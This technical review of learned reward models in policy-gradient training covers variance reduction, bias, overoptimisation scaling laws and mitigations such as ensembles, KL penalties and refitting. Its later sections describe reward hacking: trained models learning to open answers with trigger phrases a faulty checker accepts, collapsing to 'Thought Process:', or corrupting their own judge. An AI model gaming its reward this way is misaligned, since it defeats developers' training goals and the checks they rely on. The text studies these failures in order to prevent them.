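When nobody knows the odds, the learner has to estimate them from past outcomes. The usual method is regression. A model R̂(s,a) predicts the reward for each state and action, and training reduces the average squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that arrived. For a given state and action, that average is

E[(r − R̂)² | s,a] = Var(r|s,a) + (R̂ − Q(s,a))².

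The first term is the outcome noise, which no prediction can change. The second is zero only when R̂ equals the expected reward. A model trained only on 0s and 1s for option A therefore settles near 0.6. Cho derives the same result for a finite sample, where the mean is the number with the smallest average squared distance from the observations. Other losses can lead to different predictions. For example, the median minimises the absolute error, and the median reward of option A is 1.

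The size of the loss is a poor guide to whether the model is useful. In the two-option problem, a perfect model has an average loss of 0.245, all of it from noise in the outcomes. A model that predicts 0.55 for both options cannot help the learner choose between them, yet its loss is 0.2475, only 1 per cent higher.

### What pooling past outcomes adds

Averaging N independent rewards divides the variance by N, but a reward model does not always give a more precise gradient estimate than ordinary updates on the same data. Suppose the learner has played each of two options 100 times, choosing between them at even odds. The estimated difference in reward has a standard error of 0.07, and the true difference is 0.1. The gradient is 0.25 times the difference, so the model's estimate of it has a standard error of 0.0175. Averaging the ordinary gradient estimates over the same 200 plays gives the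 same standard error, √(0.06125/200) = 0.0175.

Estimating each option's average reward starts to help once the policy has changed, because the averages don't depend on how often the policy picks each option. Old gradient estimates apply only to the old policy. When p has risen to 0.9, a learner that sums over both options can still use the old averages, and the standard error is still 70 per cent of the size of the gradient. A learner that relies on fresh realised rewards would need about 565 new plays to match that precision. A neural network can pool data even more widely, across similar states and actions, but this risks systematic error where the similarity is misleading.

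Pooling has two drawbacks. First, the model's error stays the same in every update until it gets new data, so further updates do not average it out. Second, the data can become outdated as the policy changes. This affects estimates of the expected return, which depends on what the policy does later, but not estimates of the expected reward for a single step, which depends only on the state and action. Cho describes the same problem in predicting the average reward in a state. Many old samples no longer fit the current policy, and the method is exact in the limit only if the policy changes slowly and the predictor adapts quickly.

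### Reward estimation in the critic

An early test of this idea in deep reinforcement learning came from Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who were concerned with noisy sensors and inconsistent human feedback in robotics. They put the estimate into the training of the critic. A critic learns V(s), the expected return from state s, by moving its prediction towards a target made up of the next reward and its own prediction for the next state:

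G = r + γV(s′).

In a small environment, R̂ can be the mean of N rewards recorded for the same state, action and next state. Its variance is Var(r)/N, and its covariance with γV(s′) is also 1/N of the original. Subtracting the variance of the old target from that of the new one, Ĝ, gives

Var(Ĝ) − Var(G) = −(1 − 1/N) × (Var(r) + 2 Cov(r, γV(s′))).

The variance falls if the last bracket is positive. Romoff and colleagues assume that the covariance is zero or more, which is enough to ensure this. The covariance is zero when the reward does not depend on the next state, and they expect it to be positive in most other cases.

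Replacing the sampled reward with its average increases the target's variance if the reward and the next state's value have a strongly negative covariance. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a player receives 1 now or moves to a state worth 1 later. Without discounting, the target is 1 either way and has no variance. If the learner replaces the reward with its average for the action, 0.5, the target becomes either 0.5 or 1.5. Keeping a separate average for each next state avoids this problem.

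In larger environments, R̂ is a separate neural network, trained with squared error alongside the policy and the critic. The critic learns from R̂ + γV(s′), and the policy learns from advantages that use the same estimate. A badly initialised reward network sometimes made training diverge, so Romoff and colleagues started with a mixture of estimated and sampled rewards and phased out the sampled part over the first fifth of training.

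### The 2018 results

Romoff and colleagues ran their main experiments with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. They used four robot tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Reacher), with ten random seeds for each setting. They corrupted the rewards by adding Gaussian noise, replacing some rewards with random numbers between −1 and 1, or setting some rewards to 0. They compared their method with the better of two baselines, plain PPO and a version whose critic also learned to predict the reward as a side task.

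Reward estimation gave an average gain of 176 per cent at the highest level of Gaussian noise, a standard deviation of 0.4, but an average loss of 7.6 per cent with no noise. When 60 to 80 per cent of the rewards were missing, it made almost no difference, with average changes between −5 and +4 per cent, although it helped considerably at 90 and 95 per cent. Romoff and colleagues suggest that the reward network performed poorly because most of its training examples were zeros. The baselines also performed well in some of these settings. On HalfCheetah, the better one still scored 1,239 with 90 per cent of rewards missing, compared with 1,463 with none missing.

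The percentage gains need careful interpretation because each is the difference between the method's score and the better baseline's, divided by the gap between that baseline's score and a random policy's. When noise lowers the baseline to near the random policy's score, the divisor approaches zero and the percentage becomes very large. On HalfCheetah with 40 per cent of rewards replaced at random, the better baseline scored −305, the random policy −272 and reward estimation 368, for a reported gain of 2,044 per cent. On Reacher with 95 per cent of rewards missing, the reported gain was 83 per cent, but the learned policy scored −44.3, slightly worse than the random policy's −43.1.

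A steadier scale sets random play at 0 per cent and the best noise-free baseline at 100 per cent. On that scale, the raw MuJoCo scores at the highest Gaussian noise average 30 per cent for the better baseline and 53 per cent for reward estimation. The improvement is large, and these figures are easier to interpret than 176 per cent.

The same problem affects the Atari results. Those experiments used advantage actor-critic (A2C), which trains a policy and a critic together, on six games with three seeds each. The table shows results for four of the games, with a noise standard deviation of 0.3.

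| Game | Random play | Better baseline, no noise | Estimation, no noise | Better baseline, noise | Estimation, noise | Reported gain with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 274.6 | 271.2 | 29.8 | 221.6 | 682% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 10.0 | 9.9 | −20.4 | −15.1 | 1,883% |
| Qbert | 164 | 7,332 | 4,639 | 713 | 3,218 | 457% |
| Seaquest | 68 | 1,381 | 993 | 297 | 468 | 75% |

In Breakout, reward estimation preserved most of the noise-free score. In Pong, where the first player to 21 points wins, the largest percentage in the table corresponds to the difference between losing by about 20 points and by about 15.

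Romoff and colleagues also measured the variance of the critic's targets and report average reductions of 60, 77 and 63 per cent for the three kinds of corruption. But the variance fell even when they added no noise, by 21 per cent on Walker2d and by more than 99 per cent on Reacher. The rewards in those runs were deterministic, so the network must have smoothed away real differences in reward. Error relative to the true reward is a better measure than variance. On HalfCheetah at the highest Gaussian noise, the mean squared error was 0.160 for the sampled rewards and 0.006 for the estimates. With no noise, the sampled reward has no error, so using an estimate can only add error.

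### What the model needs as input

A reward model can take the state alone, the state and action, or the state, action and next state, and it averages the reward over whatever it does not receive. R(s,a,s′) averages only over the noise that remains once the next state is known. R(s,a) also averages over the next state, and R(s) averages over the policy's actions as well.

In a one-step problem, R(s) provides no learning signal because it does not depend on the action. Like a baseline, it adds nothing to the average update. In the two-option problem at even odds, R(s) is 0.55 for both options. With a baseline of 0.55, every update is zero, so the variance is zero too. An estimate of R(s) also becomes outdated as the policy changes. At p = 0.9, the average reward is 0.59, while R(s,a) is still 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B.

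With more than one step, the learner can still learn about an action through the value of the state it leads to. This is why Romoff and colleagues could use R(s), a reward model that receives only the state, on Atari, where the reward often comes several steps after the action that earned it. R(s) fails when the action itself is penalised. Reacher penalises large forces on the motors, and the state alone does not show which actions incur the penalty. Without noise, R(s) led to a score of −99.9 on Reacher, far below random play, while R(s,a) reached −6.5, the same as plain PPO. On Hopper, R(s) did as well as the other two, and at the highest Gaussian noise it did best.

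The main MuJoCo results used R(s,a,s′), but R(s,a) often did better. At the highest Gaussian noise, R(s,a) scored 868 on HalfCheetah and 1,362 on Walker2d, compared with 563 and 1,000 for R(s,a,s′). The simulated dynamics are deterministic, so including the next state gives the model more inputs but no new information.

An estimate for each state is still useful as a baseline. *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) interprets GRPO's group mean as an estimate of the model's success rate on a prompt. This estimate is unbiased but gets noisier as the group gets smaller.

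### Keeping the real rewards in the estimate

Romoff and colleagues discard the sampled reward once they have an estimate, so any error in the estimate goes straight into training. Pankov (2018), in *Reward-estimation variance elimination in sequential decision processes*, keeps the sampled rewards and uses the model only to cancel noise. Let Q̃(s,a) be a learned estimate of the expected return, and V̄(s) its average over the policy's actions. The estimated return from step t is

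Q̂ₜ = Q̃(sₜ,aₜ) + Σᵢ γⁱ⁻ᵗ [ rᵢ + γV̄(sᵢ₊₁) − Q̃(sᵢ,aᵢ) ],

where the sum runs from step t to the end of the episode, and V̄ is zero after the last step. Each bracket compares what happened at a step with what the model predicted. If the model is exact and the environment is deterministic, every bracket is zero and Q̂ₜ is the true expected return. If the model is wrong, each later prediction enters the sum once for the action taken and once as an average over all actions, so the errors cancel on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the model is.

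To remove the noise from the current action as well, Pankov multiplies the score by Q̂ₜ − Q̃(sₜ,aₜ) and adds back the exact gradient of the model's average. The variance then disappears if the model is exact and the dynamics are deterministic. In practice, Pankov approximates the value function by a quadratic, so zero variance also requires either a quadratic value function or a policy with little randomness.

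Pankov tested the method on a particle diffusing along a line, with each episode divided into N steps. The variance of the gradient grew in proportion to N with ordinary baselines, including one that depended on the action. Pankov's method kept it to about 2 per cent of the squared gradient as N grew, which was lower by a factor of roughly 10N. The predictions came from the known mathematical solution for one choice of parameters, so the experiment did not test a learned model, and Pankov left standard benchmarks to later work.

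The method removes the noise caused by the policy's later actions, but not the noise caused by randomness in the environment. In the two-option problem, the variance would stay at 0.06125 even if the model had the exact probabilities, because the formula still contains the random reward.

### Later tests

Chen, Zhu and Perrault used the method of Romoff and colleagues as a baseline in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024). They point out that averaging works only if the corruption leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose a faulty sensor reports a true reward of 1 as −10 one time in five. The average report is −1.2, so an action with a true reward of 0 looks better. Their model divides the range of rewards into intervals, predicts the probability of each, and corrects the observed reward towards the most likely interval. In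 this example, it would recover the true reward of 1. Their methods achieved the best return, or came within 5 per cent of it, in 44 of 48 settings with this kind of corruption, compared with 11 for the best existing method.

This is an argument against the mean only when the noise is measurement error. When the randomness belongs to the task, the learner should maximise the mean, and the most likely reward can mislead. For example, an option that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 has the same most likely reward as one that gives 1 with probability 0.9.

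Language agents rarely write the same sentence twice, so averaging rewards over identical actions would usually leave one sample per average (N = 1). *ARIA* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses numerical representations of the text to group sentences with similar meanings, and gives each sentence its group's average reward. Sentences share an average only if the conversations preceding them also match group by group. This removes the variance within groups, but also any real difference between the sentences in a group. Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting bias is small if those sentences have nearly the same rewards and consequences. They keep splitting the groups until further splits barely change the average rewards.

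They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on two negotiation games and two guessing games, using 1,000 games per scenario in each round. After one round, the model won 53.2 per cent of bargaining games, compared with 50.1 per cent for the best competing method, and 45.8 per cent of price negotiation games, compared with 42.4 per cent. After three rounds, its win rates were 58.0 and 48.8 per cent. Much of the improvement came from the pooling, according to an ablation in which the full method did 17.9 per cent better than the other variants on bargaining and 13.8 per cent better on negotiation. In an online version, a reward model starts from the pooled rewards and keeps training on new games so that it stays accurate as the policy changes.

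### Averaging a noisy judge

A language model used as a judge also gives noisy rewards, since it may pass an answer once and fail the same answer the next time. If it passes a given answer with probability μ, a single verdict has variance μ(1 − μ), which is at most 1/4. Averaging K independent verdicts divides this variance by K.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) applies this to instructions with several requirements. A language model turns each prompt into a checklist of K yes-or-no questions, a judge answers each question separately, and the reward is the fraction of yes answers. If the judge's errors on different questions are independent, the variance is at most 1/(4K).

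Errors on the same answer are often correlated, and then the covariances between the verdicts add to the variance. If each verdict has variance v and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

(v/K) × (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.3, eight checks reduce the variance to 0.39v, and adding more checks cannot bring it below 0.3v. Eight independent checks would reduce it to 0.125v.

Repeated verdicts on the same question and answer are independent samples, so their average approaches the judge's average verdict. If the judge wrongly passes an answer 70 per cent of the time, more votes bring the average closer to 0.7, and a majority vote becomes nearly certain to be wrong. A checklist of K different questions can correct some of these mistakes because each question is easier, but it also changes the objective. An answer that meets seven of eight requirements earns 0.875, although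 it fails the instruction as a whole. Dash and colleagues prove that when the bias from partial credit is large enough, a checklist of any length gives a less accurate gradient than a single verdict.

Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Cohere, and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. With a 20-billion-parameter judge, the score rose from 73.9 per cent to 84.2 when the judge used a checklist and to 80.8 when it gave one overall verdict. With a 120-billion-parameter judge, the scores were 85.0 per cent with the checklist and 85.6 with the overall verdict. They interpret this as support for the variance argument, since the checklist helped only the smaller, noisier judge. But that judge also made fewer systematic mistakes with a checklist. It recognised 87 per cent of satisfied requirements, but only 48 per cent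 of fully correct answers when it judged them as a whole. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this gain in accuracy from that of the reduction in noise.

Runs in which the model acted as its own judge provide a more direct test of averaging. Raising the number of votes per question from three to eight increased the score from 76.3 to 77.0 per cent. Dash and colleagues do not treat this result as evidence of a general trend.

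Extra checks also use compute that could go towards more answers. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) analyses this trade-off for REINFORCE. More episodes also average out noise in the rewards, so the choice under a fixed budget is between many episodes with noisy rewards that take less compute and fewer episodes with accurate ones.

Let V be the variance of one gradient estimate with noise-free rewards, and W the variance that a single check adds. If generating an answer takes compute c₀ and each check takes compute c, the best number of independent checks per answer is √(Wc₀/(Vc)). This is about three when the two variances are equal and generating an answer takes ten times as much compute as a check. If the checks' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the best number falls to about two.

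## What goes wrong when the reward model is wrong

More data, votes or checks can average away the noise in a reward model, but not its systematic errors. Some of these errors don't affect learning, while other, much smaller ones lead the policy to choose the wrong action.

### The bias

Let e(s,a) = R̂(s,a) − Q(s,a) be the model's error. With a baseline b, the learner's average update is E[(R̂ − b) ∇log π(a|s)], and the true gradient is the same expression with Q in place of R̂. The difference between them is

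Bias = E[ e(s,a) ∇log π(a|s) ],

the average of the model's error times the score.

An error that is equal for all actions in a state cancels out of this average, just as a baseline does. A reward model can overrate every answer to one prompt by 0.3 and underrate every answer to another by some other fixed amount without adding bias. Bias comes only from errors that differ between actions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared length of the bias in a state is at most the variance of the error across the policy's actions times the mean squared length of the score. Sutton and colleagues make the same point about critics, which must get the relative values of the actions right in each state but not their absolute values.

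In an episode with several steps, this holds if R̂ estimates the expected return. If R̂ estimates only the reward for the next step, an error shared by all the actions in a state can still do harm, because it makes earlier actions that lead to that state look better or worse than they are.

### Compatible features

Errors that differ between actions are also harmless if the policy's parameters cannot act on the difference. Sutton and colleagues turned this into a precise condition, known as compatible features. It has two parts. The model f(s,a), with parameters w, must satisfy

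∇_w f(s,a) = ∇_θ log π(a|s),

which in practice means that f is a weighted sum of the components of the score. And w must minimise the squared error over the states and actions that the current policy visits. At the minimum, the derivative of the squared error is zero, so E[(Q − f) ∇_w f] = 0. Substituting the score for ∇_w f gives E[(Q − f) ∇log π(a|s)] = 0. The left side is the bias with its sign reversed, so the bias is zero even if f is a poor fit to Q.

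Suppose a policy has one parameter, which changes the probability of option A and always splits the rest equally between B and C. The expected rewards are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and each option currently has a probability of one third. The scores are 2/3 for A and −1/3 for both B and C. The best compatible model rates A at 0.2 above the average reward and B and C at 0.1 below it. It is wrong by 0.2 for both B and C, since B is 0.1 above the average and C is 0.3 below. The model still gives the exact gradient, about 0.067, because changing the parameter cannot favour B over C.

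The condition has limited practical use. Petit, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2019), in *All-Action Policy Gradient Methods*, call it stringent and hard to satisfy with anything but a linear model, and a neural network that rates whole answers does not satisfy it. The scores also change with the policy, so the learner has to keep refitting the model. If the learner fits the model to the same plays it uses for the update, then at the minimum the average of f times the score equals the average of the realised reward times the score. This is the ordinary noisy estimate, so any reduction in variance has to come from other data.

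### Two wrong models

In the two-option problem, the true expected rewards are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, and the true gradient at even odds is 0.025. Suppose one model estimates the rewards at 0.9 and 0.8, both 0.3 too high. With the average estimate, 0.85, as the baseline, every play still gives a gradient estimate of exactly 0.025.

Another model estimates 0.55 for A and 0.58 for B. Its errors are −0.05 and +0.08, and its average squared error is 0.00445, about a twentieth of the first model's 0.09. On a test set of realised rewards, its loss would be 0.249, compared with 0.335 for the first model and 0.245 for a perfect one. But it wrongly ranks B above A. With a baseline of 0.565, every play gives a gradient estimate of −0.0075. The policy moves steadily towards B and ends up earning 0.5 per play instead of 0.6.

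The squared error of the reward estimates is thus a poor guide to the quality of the gradient. The mean squared error of the gradient estimate is a better measure, but it can also be misleading. For the second model it is (−0.0075 − 0.025)² = 0.00106, all of it squared bias. The average of n real plays has a mean squared error of 0.06125/n, which is larger than the model's for any n up to 57. Yet the average of 57 plays has the right sign about 78 per cent of the time, while the model's estimate always has the wrong sign.

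Over many updates, most of the sampling noise cancels, while the reward model's error accumulates. If the learner makes ten small updates, each from the sampled rewards of 57 new plays, the total movement is in the right direction about 99 per cent of the time. Ten updates from the reward model move the policy ten times as far in the wrong direction as one update would.

A standard bound from optimisation theory shows when each kind of error matters. Suppose the gradient of J changes by at most μ times the distance moved in parameter space. A step of size δ along an estimate ĝ then raises J, on average, by at least

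δ ∇J·E[ĝ] − (μδ²/2) E‖ĝ‖².

The first term depends only on the average direction of the estimate. Noise affects the second term, which contains δ² and so matters relatively little when steps are small. At δ = 1/μ, the bound simplifies to (‖∇J‖² − MSE)/(2μ), where MSE is the mean squared error of the gradient estimate. MSE is therefore the right criterion for a single large step, but policy-gradient training takes many small steps.

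Petit and colleagues derive a bound of this kind for biased critics and conclude that bias can speed up learning if it points in the same direction as the true gradient, or slow it down if it points the opposite way. For example, a model that estimates 0.7 for A and 0.47 for B gives a gradient of 0.0575. It has the same squared error as the model that prefers B, but the learner reaches A sooner than it would with the true odds.

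They also measured the error from bias that sampling more actions can't remove. On a task of balancing an inverted pendulum, they averaged the critic's estimates over more and more sampled actions in each state. The mean squared error of the gradient fell towards a positive value that came from the critic's own error, and the gap above that value shrank in proportion to one over the number of actions.

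### How errors grow during training

A fixed reward model can be accurate at the start of training and harmful later, because training moves the policy towards actions with high estimated rewards, and high estimates are more likely than low ones to be overestimates.

Suppose the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds independent normal errors with the same standard deviation. If the learner picks the answer with the highest estimate out of ten, that estimate is on average 2.18 above the mean, but the answer's true reward is on average only 1.09 above it. With 1,000 answers, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29, so the overestimate roughly doubles even though the reward model is the same. In this example, the true reward still rises with the estimate, but on average by only half as much.

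Errors on rare actions can cause worse trouble. If the model overrates one answer in 10,000 by a full point and is right about all the others, its mean squared error is 0.0001. But if a policy learns to give this kind of answer every time, the model overrates every answer it gives by a full point. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that a low enough test error guarantees a policy close to the best one. But for any fixed test error, however small, there are realistic data distributions for which the resulting policy can be much worse than the best.

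This does not contradict *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), which proves that errors on answers with a low initial probability have a negligible effect on training, even with exact gradients. The proof fixes the length of training in advance, and the highest initial probability it covers shrinks exponentially with that length. An error that is harmless in a short run can therefore still dominate a longer one.

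Collecting new outcomes as the policy changes corrects some of the model's errors but not others. With the model that estimates 0.55 for A and 0.58 for B, the policy moves towards B, new plays of B bring its estimate down to 0.5, and the policy moves back towards A. If the model instead has B right at 0.5 but underrates A at 0.45, the policy again moves towards B, and new plays of B leave its estimate at 0.5. Once the probability of A has fallen to 1 per cent, it takes about 10,000 plays to get 100 more results for A, and their average still has a standard error of 0.049, about as large as the gap between the two estimates. If the policy stops choosing A altogether, there are no new results to correct the model's estimate of A.

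### Overoptimisation of reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how these errors affect language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

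They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far each method had moved the policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy, which is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. Its unit is the nat. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score closely followed

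R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. In both cases the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs with n up to 1,000, and then tested it at n = 60,000, where it still held.

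Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute α and β to different errors. Selecting for independent noise, as in the example with 1,000 answers, makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but cannot make the gold score fall. The slower rise shows up in α. They expect the fall, and so most of β, to come from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

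*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted GPT-4's judgements of the answers well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for a particular curve.

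Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

The limit from K is the square-root growth that Gao and colleagues saw early in training. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about any others. If true rewards are normally distributed, the best of m answers is only about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average.

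To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. Log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the exact form is uncertain for that proxy. The growth is clearly slow, though, and remained so when noise changed a third of the labels. This 500-fold increase in M raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent. Under the rule, ten times as much data justifies a KL divergence about 2.3 nats larger. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so the rule still needs testing in policy-gradient training.

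### Errors that help

Shang and colleagues show that some errors in the reward speed up learning. Under their assumptions, policy-gradient training raises the logit of an answer at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.1, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.82, so the best and mediocre answers have similar advantages, 1.82 and 1.62. But the mediocre answer is 100 times as likely, so its logit rises about 89 times as fast. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time, and then improves very slowly because the best answer has become even rarer.

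A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 avoids this delay. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. The proof assumes exact gradients and a simple policy with a single prompt, and the benefit disappears if the policy never samples the best answer.

A similar effect appeared when a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, giving half the reward for each could leave the model satisfying only the easy one. Rewarding only answers that met both constraints sometimes taught it both. In other cases, partial rewards worked and all-or-nothing rewards failed.

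Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it prefers the better answer. This measure counts all ranking errors equally. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and compared the gains in gold reward. Ranking accuracy usually predicted the gain better when it ignored mistakes about answers rated below the policy's average. But the correlation was below 0.4 for every version they tried, and sometimes negative. A reward model's usefulness depends on the policy it trains, so a score from a fixed test set can only partly predict it.

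### Random and exploitable checker errors

Some checker mistakes in RLVR are much more harmful than others. If the false positive rate ρ⁺ and the false negative rate ρ⁻ add up to less than 1, random mistakes only shrink the average update, to 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ times its proper size.

Training can tolerate a surprising amount of such noise. Gupta and Joshi review an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0 per cent on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards reversed for 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. With half the rewards reversed, the two error rates add up to 1, and the model learned nothing, as the formula predicts. The formula is less reliable for other models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed with only 30 per cent reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

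Systematic errors depend on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. Suppose two checkers each accept 1 per cent of wrong answers at the start of training. The first accepts them at random, which makes the average update 1 per cent too short. The second accepts every wrong answer that begins with a certain phrase and rejects the rest. A policy can learn to begin every answer with that phrase, and the second checker will then accept all of its wrong answers.

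Egashira and colleagues tested the effect of a faulty checker on arithmetic problems. Trained with an accurate checker, the model solved 85.6 per cent of them. Accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent when the checker also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", and levelled off at 64.3 per cent when it accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly". The model did not exploit a trigger word that worked only half the time. The damage was greater when the model initially used the trigger more often and when using it earned more extra reward.

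The same thing happens without planted errors. Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a judge that tended to accept any response that opened like a piece of reasoning, and 94 per cent of the model's outputs became just the words "Thought Process:". But Zhang found that incomplete unit tests for code raised the training reward by 8.4 points and had almost no effect on accuracy on new problems. The tests accepted some wrong programs, but the policy did not learn to produce more of them.

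Gupta and Joshi conclude from such results that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. This has good support in controlled tasks, but the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in their synthesis that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical.

A model that judges its own answers can raise its reward even more easily, because training can change the judge. When Dash and colleagues trained a model on its own verdicts without safeguards, the measured reward rose, but the model's IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent within 400 steps. The judge had begun to approve almost everything. To counter this, they kept training the judge on examples with known answers and penalised a general rise in approvals.

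### Refitting on new data

Refitting the reward model on the current policy's answers addresses the cause of the problem most directly. Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final gold score by βd log k, assuming α and β stay the same in every round. Going from one round to two then adds 0.69βd, but going from three to four adds only 0.29βd. Refitting also leaves the part of the error in α unchanged.

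*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF on a policy with 410 million parameters, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters in place of people. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round but did not disappear, and most methods gained little after the third round. Training each new reward model on the data from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest data, which cannot correct the reward model's errors on actions the policy has since abandoned. Restarting the policy from its original parameters in every round was safest, because a policy carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

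Refitting can also target known exploits. Li and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, retrained a judge on strings that had made it accept wrong answers, and this prevented all eight collapses they had seen before. A new search still found strings that made the retrained judge accept 9 to 31 per cent of wrong answers.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately. Averaging their scores reduces errors that differ from model to model, but not errors they share. Taking the lowest score is more cautious. Suppose three models score one answer 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58, and a more unusual answer 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. Both average 0.6, but a learner that uses the lowest score prefers the first answer, on which the models agree more closely.

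*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed combining ensembles with cautious rules of this kind. Wolf and colleagues report that plain averaging brought only limited improvement in that work, so they also tested taking the minimum of the models' scores. Neither averaging nor taking the minimum helps when all the models make the same mistake, which is common if they share training data or a base model. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that the errors of nine leading language-model judges are so correlated that the panel is worth about two independent votes.

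### Penalties for leaving known territory

Most training from human feedback subtracts a penalty from the reward model's score R̂ to keep the policy close to answers on which the reward model has data. The penalty is λ times the KL divergence from the initial policy. The best policy under this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its initial probability times e^(R̂/λ).

Suppose all answers are equally good, but the reward model again overrates by 1 the answers that make up one in 10,000 of the initial policy's output. The best policy gives an overrated answer 1.5 per cent of the time with λ = 0.2, 69 per cent of the time with λ = 0.1, and almost always with λ = 0.05. A penalty that looks adequate can therefore fail after a modest change in its strength or in the size of the model's error. Because the penalty depends only on the probabilities, it holds back a rare answer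 that really is better by 1 just as strongly.

The evidence for such penalties is mixed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so it helped only in the way that stopping training earlier would. They caution that this result may depend on their settings. Fluri and colleagues prove that a reward model with low test error can still lead to a poor policy even when training includes such a penalty.

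### Early stopping

If the true reward rises before it falls, the developer can stop training at the peak. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall, and bounds how much reward the learner gives up. Aouad and colleagues' rougher rule is to let the KL divergence grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Early stopping helps only if the reward model is correct at the start of training. With estimates of 0.55 and 0.58, the first update already lowers the true reward, so it is better not to train at all. The proxy score rises throughout, so detecting the drop requires measuring the true reward. Even a few measurements can be enough if the drop is large. For example, if the true reward falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the difference estimated from 400 realised outcomes per policy has a standard error of 0.035, a little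 over a third of the drop.

Periodically switching to a trusted checker is a stronger measure, but the switches may have to be frequent. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a trusted checker at every tenth step was enough to make a permanent plateau temporary. Preventing collapse required one at every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

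## Dense rewards and reward shaping

A learner can learn almost nothing from a reward even when the reward has no error or noise. Suppose a learner makes 20 choices, each between a right option and a wrong one, and receives 1 if all 20 are right and 0 otherwise. The choices fully determine the reward, so there is no outcome noise. But a learner that picks each option half the time succeeds about once in a million attempts. Each failed attempt has a reward of 0, so its gradient estimate is 0 and the policy doesn't change. Subtracting the batch's average reward as a baseline doesn't help, because that average is also 0 when every attempt fails.

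Exact expectations help very little here. The expected return is about 0.000002 after a right first choice and 0 after a wrong one. If the policy has one logit per choice, the true gradient for each logit is about 0.0000005.

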